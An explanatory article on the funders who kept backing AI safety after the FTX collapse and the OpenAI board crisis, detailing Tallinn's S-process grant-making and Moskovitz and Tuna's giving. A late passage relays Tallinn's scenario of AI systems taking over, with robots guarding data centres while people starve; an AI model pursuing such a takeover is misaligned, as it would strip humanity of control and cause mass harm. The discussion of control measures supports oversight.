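# Technology leaders who kept supporting AI safety through the backlash against effective altruism

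## What was the backlash, and who did not join it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. During the 2010s its donors became some of the main funders of AI safety, which covers research, policy work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, went bankrupt. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, and many people in Silicon Valley blamed effective altruists. After these crises, a good number of founders and investors turned against the movement, and against AI safety along with it.

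Four wealthy technologists either did not join the backlash or joined it only partly: Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin and Elon Musk. They supported AI safety in different ways and had different interests at stake, and not all of them were effective altruists.

### From mosquito nets to AI

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, defined it to Yascha Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* as asking how you can do the most good with your time or money, and then doing it. He thinks this idea is uncontroversial, and that people confuse it with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. A reviewer for Lawfare, however, describes the movement as an offshoot of utilitarian philosophy. Early on, effective altruists compared charities roughly as an investor compares companies, and concluded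 that dull things like mosquito nets might save more lives than flashier and costlier projects.

The same arithmetic led some of them to AI. Suppose a project would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives in expectation (the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability), not counting later generations. MacAskill puts the cost of saving a child's life at a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, saving 8,000 lives by ordinary means would cost $40 million, so the extinction project is the better use of money if it costs less than that. But nobody can check the one-in-a-million figure, and a research grant may just as well have reduced the risk by nothing. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) dismissed expected value itself as an "invented" variable. That is unfair, because expected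 value is a standard tool of probability theory, but the criticism does fit many of the numbers people put into it.

Effective altruists came to worry about nuclear war, pandemics and AI as existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, was writing about how to make a powerful AI friendly by 2001, about a decade before effective altruism had a name. Gulf Times therefore gives the movement too much credit when it says that its turn to these risks spawned the field of AI safety.

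Effective altruism brought money and people to AI safety. Effective altruists mixed with Yudkowsky's readers, who call themselves rationalists, in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the AI companies also were. Donors such as Moskovitz paid for non-profits, research groups, forecasting centres and conferences, and some of the money went to the AI companies. According to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz funded, gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years, and the foundation's Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers, one of whom was married to Karnofsky, left to found a competitor, Anthropic. It is widely believed that they left because they thought OpenAI was taking too few precautions. So by 2022, an investor in Silicon Valley could hardly come across AI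 safety without also coming across effective altruism.

### FTX, the manifesto and the OpenAI board

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was the movement's great success story, and said he had gone into finance to give the money away. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Gamboa (2022) reported that nearly all of his fortune, estimated at $24 billion earlier that year, had vanished. The FTX Foundation and related non-profits said they had donated $190 million. MacAskill and four colleagues resigned from the Future Fund, the foundation's arm for long-term causes, and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of its grants. Some of the recipients worked on AI safety. "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed," MacAskill wrote in a statement carried by Deccan Herald, though he rejected the suggestion that the movement shared responsibility for Bankman-Fried's actions.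 Bankman-Fried and his associates had also invested $500 million in the AI company Anthropic. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

The ideological attack came from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, the view that technology, and especially AI, should advance as fast as possible with little restraint. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, announced it in May 2022 under his Twitter pseudonym, Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from thermodynamics, arguing that evolution favours whatever captures and uses more energy, and that markets are a form of intelligence that does this for a whole civilisation. It claims that regulators work with models too crude to steer such a system and only reduce the variety it needs in order to adapt. It concludes that the system should be left to run, against the wishes of what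 it calls "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine about as capable as a person at most tasks). The argument has an obvious flaw, which is that a tendency of the universe gives nobody a reason to help it along. One reader made this point in a comment below the notes, comparing the argument to a doctor refusing to treat a cancer because the patient's nutrients ought to return to the soil.

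On 16 October 2023, accelerationism gained a much more powerful advocate when Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), declared his belief in it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He also listed ideas that he blamed for a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology, starting with "existential risk" and including sustainability and tech ethics. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that the passage on medicine would have made a powerful case on its own, but that the list of enemies spoiled it. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described him as someone who often voices what other technologists and investors think, and whom the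 Senate majority leader listened to.

A month later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board ran a non-profit that controlled the for-profit business, and it had a duty to see that the company's AI benefited humanity, even at the expense of investors such as Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but, as CJR (2023) noted, did not explain what they meant. The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sided against him, as did three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of effective altruism's central organisations. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Executives and investors, including the head of Airbnb, mobilised for Altman, and within a week he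 had his job back.

Semafor called the OpenAI affair effective altruism's second major crisis in a year. It is less clear how far the movement caused it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists and that their dealings with the movement mostly concerned AI safety. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, in the Star-Advertiser, traces the firing to years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance of profit and prestige. But the directors themselves cited Altman's lack of candour, not safety, so the popular story that effective altruists fired him to slow AI down relied heavily on the directors' career histories.

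### What the critics objected to

Andreessen had set out most of the case in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on a16z's website. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, he wrote, and it has no goals because, like a toaster, it is not alive. He also asked what observation would prove the worriers wrong, a reasonable question that safety advocates should answer. His argument about goals is weaker. A chess program is not alive either, but it still plays to win, and the worry is about systems that pursue a target competently, whether or not they are alive.

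Andreessen then questioned the motives of people who supported AI regulation, using a story economists tell about American Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban and bootleggers made money from it. He claimed that believers in AI regulation would likewise provide moral cover while large companies achieved regulatory capture, getting rules that served them and burdened their rivals. He counted salaried safety researchers among the bootleggers ("paid to be doomers") and described the whole field as an apocalyptic cult that had drawn in rich donors, including Bankman-Fried. The same reasoning would discredit Andreessen's own opinion, since his firm invests in AI.

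Vinod Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, was angrier at the board than at effective altruism itself. In an op-ed days after the firing, he wrote that the directors' misapplied "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He repeated the charge that December at a conference that Robison (2023) covered in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk of sentient…*. There he granted that AI might kill everyone, but put the danger on a par with an asteroid strike and said the risk from China was "orders of magnitude" higher. He offered no calculation for either comparison. Only days before the firing, he had dismissed questions about OpenAI's structure with "who freaking cares?"

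### Four who kept supporting AI safety

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, co-founded Skype and later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. He has given millions to organisations tied to effective altruism. After Altman's firing, he told Semafor that the crisis exposed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. He no longer trusted companies to police themselves, but he kept funding AI safety.

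Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. No donor did more to build the institutions that the critics attacked.

Vitalik Buterin co-created Ethereum, a blockchain network with its own cryptocurrency. Six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, he published a reply, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). He agreed that delaying technology does great harm, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not find the right direction. He proposed speeding up the technologies that favour defence and decentralisation, which he called d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. He thanked Tallinn, among others, for comments on the draft.

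Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI, fell out with Altman, and started a rival laboratory, xAI, in 2023. He had warned of AI's dangers for years, and in August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take safety measures. The governor vetoed the bill.

The four men's support for AI safety took four forms, which differed in what they required of the supporter. A donor gives up money he won't get back. Someone who argues in public risks little beyond some goodwill among his peers. Someone who backs a law asks the state to bind his competitors, and possibly himself. Someone who invests in a laboratory that promises safety may do good, but he may also get very rich, so his investment is poor evidence of his motives. In the table, a dash means that a form of support had no large part in the man's record up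 to the end of 2024.

| | Gave money | Argued in public | Backed a law | Invested in a laboratory that promises safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Yes, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, his grant-making process | Yes | Indirectly, through FLI | Anthropic |
| Moskovitz | Yes, through Open Philanthropy | Yes | — | Anthropic |
| Buterin | Yes, including a large gift of cryptocurrency to FLI in 2021 | Yes, with d/acc | — | — |
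| Musk | Yes, including $10 million to FLI in 2015 | Yes | SB 1047 | OpenAI, as co-founder and donor; later his own xAI |

Musk and Buterin made those gifts before FTX collapsed, so the gifts don't show how either man behaved once the movement had become an embarrassment. Tallinn and Moskovitz are the two who kept giving afterward.

### Safety without effective altruism, and an industry without a consensus

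People on both sides of the quarrel conflated AI safety with effective altruism. Gulf Times listed Musk next to Bankman-Fried among the Silicon Valley figures who "believe in effective altruism". But someone can think advanced AI is dangerous without having an opinion on how to choose a charity, and many effective altruists give their money to malaria nets. Musk's endorsement of a safety bill does not make him an effective altruist, and Tallinn's verdict on OpenAI's board does not mean he had stopped worrying about AI.

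There was also no industry consensus against safety. Much of the evidence for the backlash consists of statements by a few prominent investors, who disagreed with one another. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and another early backer of OpenAI, was glad to see Altman return, but he said at the same conference as Khosla that people need to pay attention to the risks. In March 2024 Khosla and Andreessen argued publicly over open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. Confino (2024) covered the exchange in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker over open vs. closed AI*. Andreessen accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI, and Khosla asked whether Andreessen would have open-sourced the Manhattan Project. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined in, complaining about lobbyists who invoke "the fantasy of existential risk".

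Khosla, who had called effective altruism a religion, still opposed any slowing of AI because he thought hostile states were the greater danger. But he also wanted a safety mandate, under which the government would provide and require cyber protection for all of the most advanced AI.

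## How does Jaan Tallinn fund AI safety?

Jaan Tallinn has worked on AI safety the longest of the four men. According to ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*, an Estonian summary of a Wall Street Journal profile, he earned a degree in theoretical physics, helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa and then Skype, and came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings in 2008. The two met in 2009, and Tallinn came to believe that a sufficiently capable AI could kill everyone.

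ERR also recounts a 2011 phone call in which Tallinn told Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, who both later went to Anthropic, that he put the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe at a two-digit percentage. He compared his work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that the bomb might not exist and that trying to defuse it might be the most likely way to set it off, which is still about the best short objection to what Tallinn has done since.

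### From Cambridge to the pause letter

In 2012 Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. In 2014 he co-founded FLI with the physicist Max Tegmark and others. He later joined the board of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, according to SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography. Kahn (2020) wrote in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* that Tallinn had arguably done more about the threat from AI than any other technology investor, but was much more obscure than Musk.

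FLI published its best-known open letter in March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed. The signatories, including Tallinn and Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use that time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

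No leading laboratory paused. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers who study the present harms of AI objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and excused companies for what they were already doing. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too little. The letter failed as a policy proposal, but it shows that Tallinn kept speaking publicly after FTX collapsed. Because of Buterin's gift, FLI no longer depended on Tallinn's money by then.

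### How the S-process works

Tallinn used to make some of his grants through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a small non-profit. BERI then announced that it would hand this work on, with its adviser Andrew Critch overseeing the change, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) took over from 2019. SFF chooses who gets the money through an unusual method it calls the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation".

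For each round, SFF invites a group of evaluators called recommenders. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, known as a marginal utility function, that shows how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve falls as the applicant receives more and reaches zero where more money would be useless. The recommenders then meet, argue and revise their curves.

Tallinn draws curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets of curves and simulates many ways of delegating the money. Put simply, it assigns the next slice of the budget to the recommender Tallinn most wants to defer to at that point. That slice goes to the applicant for whom the recommender values it most, given what the applicant has already received. Tallinn can change the amounts at the end.

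Suppose a funder has $400,000 to give out in slices of $100,000. He values having Ana direct a first slice at 10 and a second at 8, and having Ben direct them at 9 and 7. He would value a third slice for either of them at less than 7, so each directs two. The table shows how much Ana and Ben value giving an applicant a first and a second slice.

| Applicant | Ana, first slice | Ana, second slice | Ben, first slice | Ben, second slice |
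|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Policy group | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Journalism project | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6 |

Ana's first slice goes to the lab, which she rates at 10, and Ben's goes to the journalism project, which he rates at 9. Ana then rates a second slice for the lab at 6 and a first slice for the policy group at 7, so her second slice goes to the policy group. Ben rates more money for the lab at only 3, because Ana has already funded its first slice, and more money for journalism at 6, so his second slice also goes to the journalism project. The lab and the policy group get $100,000 each, and the journalism project gets $200,000. The funder might then learn that the policy group has found another donor, and halve the group's grant.

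The journalism project gets half the money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the funder had averaged the two sets of scores, the lab would have received $200,000 and the other two $100,000 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) prefers the first result. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the system generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everybody likes. This makes sense in a field where nobody knows what works and the experts disagree, because a committee that averages its opinions will tend to fund projects that nobody objects to.

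The drawback is that one enthusiastic recommender can get a bad idea funded. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two of the twelve recommenders wanted to disown the recommendation publicly. SFF partly offsets this risk by creating an artificial recommender from the average of everyone's curves. It allocated $3.58 million this way in 2025, about a tenth of that year's total.

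Conflicts of interest are another worry. Two of the six recommenders on the round's main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI received a recommendation of $1.6 million. Bourgon and Soares's panel recommended only $46,000 of that, and a separate panel of three recommended nearly all the rest. Still, the field is small, and the people best placed to judge the applicants often work for one of the applicants.

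### Tracks, speculation grants and matching pledges

That separate panel belonged to the Freedom Track. SFF splits its main round into three tracks, each with its own recommenders. The Main Track covers anything that might help humanity survive and flourish. The Freedom Track funds work that prevents AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies, and the Fairness Track funds work that uses AI to "empower the disempowered". According to USC, which lists the programme for its researchers, the aims include free speech, privacy, resistance to monopolies and a say for the global majority in how AI develops.

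In practice, a Freedom label on a grant reflects who liked the applicant more than what the applicant does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) planned to distribute $10–20 million in the 2025 round, including $2–4 million for each of the two specialised tracks. The Freedom recommenders directed $13.99 million and the Fairness recommenders $1.8 million. More than half of all the money went to applicants who had asked for neither track.

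A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) round takes six to eight months, which is a long time for a small organisation to wait, so speculation grants provide money sooner. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks trusted people, called speculators, who each have a budget and can approve a request at any time of year. Aaronson (2022) wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities more or less as he saw fit. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, and SFF then guarantees them a place in the round.

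SFF deducts the speculation grant from the sum the recommenders choose, but if the grant is larger than that sum, the organisation keeps all of it. The Center for AI Safety, for example, had already received about $434,000 from speculators when the recommenders chose $289,000. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, so speculators act as gatekeepers as well as providing quick funding.

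Applicants could first choose matching pledges in the 2025 round. Instead of making a plain grant, Tallinn promises to add a fixed amount to every dollar the applicant raises elsewhere before a deadline, up to a limit. The rate ranges from 25 cents to four dollars per dollar raised, and applicants who accept a pledge get a boost in the algorithm. MIRI took $1.39 million of its funding as a dollar-for-dollar match. The Centre for the Governance of AI accepted up to $696,000 at 25 cents per dollar, so it must raise almost $2.8 million from others to collect the full amount. About $9.7 million of the $34.9 million that SFF expected to distribute in the round depended on conditions like these.

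### Did he keep giving after 2022?

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* (2020), Tallinn committed to giving at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, the currency of Buterin's Ethereum, in each year from 2020 to 2024. The figures below come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (2022), *Jaan Tallinn's 2022 Philanthropy Overview* (2023), *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* (2024) and *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025). They include grants for all causes, not just AI safety, but only grants that reached the organisations doing the work.

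| Year | Pledged minimum | Given | Above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $14.4 million | $22 million | $7.6 million |
| 2022 | $19.9 million | $23 million | $3.1 million |
| 2023 | $23.8 million | $44 million | $20.2 million |
| 2024 | $42 million | $51 million | $9 million |

Tallinn gave $45 million in the two years to the end of 2022 and $95 million in the two years after. He had promised before the backlash to give a minimum amount each year, and a higher ether price nearly doubled that minimum in 2024, which may partly explain his giving that year. But the promise doesn't explain the increase in 2023, when his minimum rose by about $4 million and his giving rose by $21 million, just when supporting the field had become embarrassing.

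Tallinn kept giving after his pledge ended. He promised at least $10 million to the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), in addition to his grants outside the fund, and the round's final total was more than $30 million. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million, including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Tallinn also put money into Lightcone Commons, a new fund that also uses the S-process.

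Newspapers give larger totals, which measure different things. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) reports that about $150 million has gone to more than 300 projects. That figure covers everything he has helped direct through SFF, for all causes, and some SFF rounds have had other funders. The $170 million reported by ERR is the sum of the AI safety gifts on his own published list, through any channel. The two figures overlap heavily, so adding them would count much of the money twice.

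Tallinn could afford to give far more. ERR puts his fortune at $12 billion, though part of it is in Anthropic, which is not yet publicly traded. The $51 million he gave in 2024 is less than half of one percent of that fortune. There was no shortage of applicants either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the recommenders' curves to calculate where another $15 million would go. METR, which measures what AI models can do unaided, would have received a further $1.21 million, more than twice the $548,000 actually recommended for it.

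When a reader of his 2024 overview asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest, Tallinn said he had none. He added that even if money stopped mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same discussion that SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested". He was explaining the matching pledges, which he hoped would push applicants to seek money more widely. That is a reasonable aim, because the organisations that had relied on Bankman-Fried learned in 2022 how risky it is to depend on one big donor. But it is a reason to help applicants find other donors, and does not show that an extra $15 million from Tallinn would have done harm.

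### Who received the money in 2025

About $29 million of the 2025 round, or 86%, went to organisations working on AI, according to a count that sorts the 89 organisations by what they do. Most of the rest went to biosecurity. The largest recommendation, $2.04 million, was for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how advanced AI might develop. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, got $1.64 million. SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to stop people buying the parts of a dangerous virus, got $1.5 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, got $1.31 million, and Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI models, got $1.13 million.

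Tallinn also funds political advocacy. Encode received $516,000 and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund received $772,000. Both had sponsored SB 1047, the bill that Musk endorsed. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, received $777,000. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation, received only $117,000, about a third of one percent of the 2025 round.

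It is much harder to say what the money achieved. Commenting on his 2021 overview, Tallinn conceded that possible side effects are an "expected value spoiler" for nearly all projects aimed at the far future, because such projects work through several steps of cause and effect. Amodei had told him something similar ten years earlier.

### What he wants governments to do

SFF gives applicants a list of Tallinn's priorities, much of which concerns how governments should restrain AI. He wants certification for data centres, speed limits on AI, laws that make people liable for the harm AI does, labelling requirements, committees that can veto dangerous projects, and off-switches. The list also includes constructive work, such as AI that assists human thinking, AI for healthcare, and controls built into the hardware.

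Several of these measures depend on one another. To enforce a speed limit or use an off-switch, a government needs to know where the large systems run, which it could learn through certification. It also needs a way to check what the chips are doing, which is why SFF held a separate round in 2024 for safeguards built into chips. Liability leaves developers free to build but makes them pay for harm afterwards, so it can deter ordinary harms but not a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

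Tallinn now argues for restraint much more publicly. In September 2026 he spent a week at the UN General Assembly in New York, the latest stop in a year of long-haul trips to warn entrepreneurs, investors and policymakers, according to ERR News' *WSJ*, an English summary of the same profile. "We are racing to build a technology that could end humanity," he said in a statement, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a similar warning. In one of his scenarios, the economy turns to serving AI systems, and robots build and guard the data centres. People can no longer resist, and they starve as the data centres take over farmland. Tallinn has also said that this story is probably not very likely, because it needs too many steps, and that he tells it because it is easy to understand. He is honest about this, but an audience that hears only the story will think he is predicting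 it.

Meelis Kull, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Tartu, said in ERR News' *AI professor* that the threat to civilisation from today's AI is "close to zero". But he thinks a system vastly more intelligent than people would be very hard to control, and he favours independent experts checking on developers. So he and Tallinn disagree mainly about how soon the danger could arrive. Governments take years to build a certification system, which is a reason to start before anyone can show that the danger is present.

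Veto committees created by law would avoid the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. The directors lost because the staff could leave for Microsoft, but a legal veto would bind Microsoft as well. It is a reasonable answer to the fragility Tallinn saw in voluntary schemes, provided that the committees' members can withstand pressure from the same companies and investors.

A national law would not bind China, however, which is why Khosla opposes any slowdown. Tallinn counts the race between the two countries among the dangers. Khosla has the stronger argument if neither country can check what the other is doing, because a government that slowed down would have to trust its rival to do the same. An agreement becomes possible if chips can reveal how their owners use them, so much of Tallinn's programme depends on hardware that engineers are still developing.

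Off-switches and vetoes also give great power to whoever controls them. Tallinn can hardly dismiss this concern, since the Freedom Track exists to prevent concentrations of authority, including in governments. Paying people to study the problem is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should control the off-switches and vetoes.

Others think Tallinn asks for too little. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk*, Miotti argues that slowing down does not address the threat of extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban. FLI has also moved toward supporting a ban. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* describes FLI's petition to halt the development of superintelligence, which Geoffrey Hinton,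 one of the founders of modern AI, has signed.

Miotti is right that a speed limit alone only delays a dangerous system. But the delay has some value if researchers use the time well. A ban would also need much the same inspections and hardware checks, so a government that had set them up for a speed limit would be better placed to enforce a ban.

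## How did Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna change their AI safety giving?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give several times as much to AI safety as Tallinn does. Moskovitz made the money, and Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, has run their philanthropy since 2011. They kept funding AI safety after FTX collapsed, but in 2024 they stopped funding some of the people and subjects that made the field look strange to outsiders, which started a long argument with their grantees. In 2025 they began giving much more to AI safety.

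### How the money moves

The couple put money into Good Ventures, their private foundation, and into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let the donor suggest grants later. According to Forbes India, they had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025. Moskovitz still had about $11 billion himself, and Good Ventures held roughly $10 billion more. The foundation's money can't go back to the couple, so if they had lost faith in AI safety, they would have had to spend it on another charitable cause.

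Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, had no full-time staff and relied on recommendations from GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff investigated possible grants and recommended the good ones, and the couple's foundation or funds paid for them. The couple could still reject recommendations, as they did in 2024.

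In global health, Coefficient Giving's staff require each dollar to do as much good as giving $2,000 to an American who earns $50,000 a year. They have no such numerical bar for AI safety. Coefficient Giving (2025) says that when the goal is to reduce the chance of catastrophe, its staff mostly compare and rank the options by judgement, because a formal calculation for each grant would be less informative. A donor who funds AI safety this way therefore has to trust the staff's judgement.

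Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the organisation worked for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", and that many people thought the two were the same. By the time of the change, other donors were providing a growing share of the money, and each programme became a fund they could join. The old name also implied an openness that the organisation no longer practised. It once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but stopped as it grew.

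### Early gifts and the OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015. One of the couple's first gifts in the field, about a decade ago, was $1 million to the Future of Life Institute. Moskovitz credits Holden Karnofsky with leading them to the subject and thinks other advisers would probably never have mentioned it. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years.

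The 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit is much more controversial, although neither the couple nor their foundation owns any part of the company. People later asked on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, whether the grant had helped start a race to build dangerous AI.

Moskovitz answered that there was an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company before 2019, when it did so. Alternatively, the original funders, who included Musk and had promised up to $1 billion, might have given more. He hoped that the grant had, if anything, slowed things down.

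This is a good answer to the charge that the couple created OpenAI, but a weaker defence of the grant itself. If OpenAI could easily have done without the money, most of the benefit had to come from Karnofsky's seat on the board, and Moskovitz admitted that it is hard to show what difference a director makes. He said only that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. So there is little evidence that the grant did much harm, and not much more evidence that it improved safety.

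### What they gave each year

After FTX's Future Fund closed, Moskovitz wrote that he and Tuna were "underfunding" existential risk. The closure had left a gap, and he had also come to expect advanced AI sooner. He said they would probably give more.

The increase was slow to reach technical research. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the organization had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, and that this was "too slow". Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed by its earlier technical grants. Berger thought the staff had also been too slow to notice that better AI models were making safety research more productive. These reasons are unrelated to effective altruism's reputation.

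The table gives the totals that Coefficient Giving has published since then. The figures for technical research come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which gives a slightly lower figure for 2024 than the earlier letter did. The wider totals come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and also include security work and field-building, which is mostly recruiting and training people.

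| Year | Technical AI safety research | Technical research, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | — | On track for over $1 billion |

Both series start in 2024, so we can't tell from them whether the couple's giving dipped in the first year after FTX collapsed. They also include some money from donors other than Good Ventures, who supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that this outside money had mostly gone to global health, so Moskovitz and Tuna probably pay for most of the AI safety work.

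The figure for 2026 is a forecast of commitments, and organisations will spend much of the money later. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, more than in all of 2025. Its staff recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the technical lab Redwood Research. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

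Other totals are hard to reconcile with these. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists $336 million for 2017 to 2024, about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given to all causes. The number comes from a LessWrong analysis. The wiki marks it as confirmed, but its automated check only compared its entry with that same analysis.

The $336 million and the $168 million for 2024 are probably not comparable, because the LessWrong analysis may have used a narrower definition of AI safety or missed some grants. It's possible that they count the same things, but then half of eight years' giving would have come in the last year, and the other seven years would have averaged $24 million, less than the OpenAI grant alone. Open Philanthropy warned that its public database gave an increasingly inaccurate picture because it generally left out other donors' money.

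An unofficial estimate puts the 2025 total at about $400 million, the sum of 226 published grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. That is about $49 million more than the official total of $351 million, perhaps because it includes policy work, which Coefficient Giving doesn't mention in describing its own figure. The official total is safer to cite, with a note on what it covers. The $1 billion forecast for 2026 is for AI safety alone, unlike the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all its causes in 2025.

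These totals are now harder to check. The central database disappeared when the organization changed its name, and each fund instead shows a selection of featured grants. It is unfortunate to publish less while the sums are growing so quickly.

### Why the giving grew so fast

In March 2026 Berger still thought AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because his staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could absorb more money later. Within months, AI giving was on track to nearly triple. Coefficient Giving says it is hurrying because rapid progress in AI made its staff think they might have only a few years. It also expects a wave of new donors, and wants organisations to be large enough by then to use the donations well.

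To move faster, the staff shortened their investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case, 12 days after the first conversation, they approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that draws top mathematicians into AI safety.

Berger's best evidence for taking chances on unproven groups is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was a side project of some students affiliated with a Stanford group when Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger notes that his wife works at MATS. But one success chosen in hindsight doesn't show how such grants do on average. A funder can also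 make many failed grants of $250,000 for the cost of one failed grant of $160 million.

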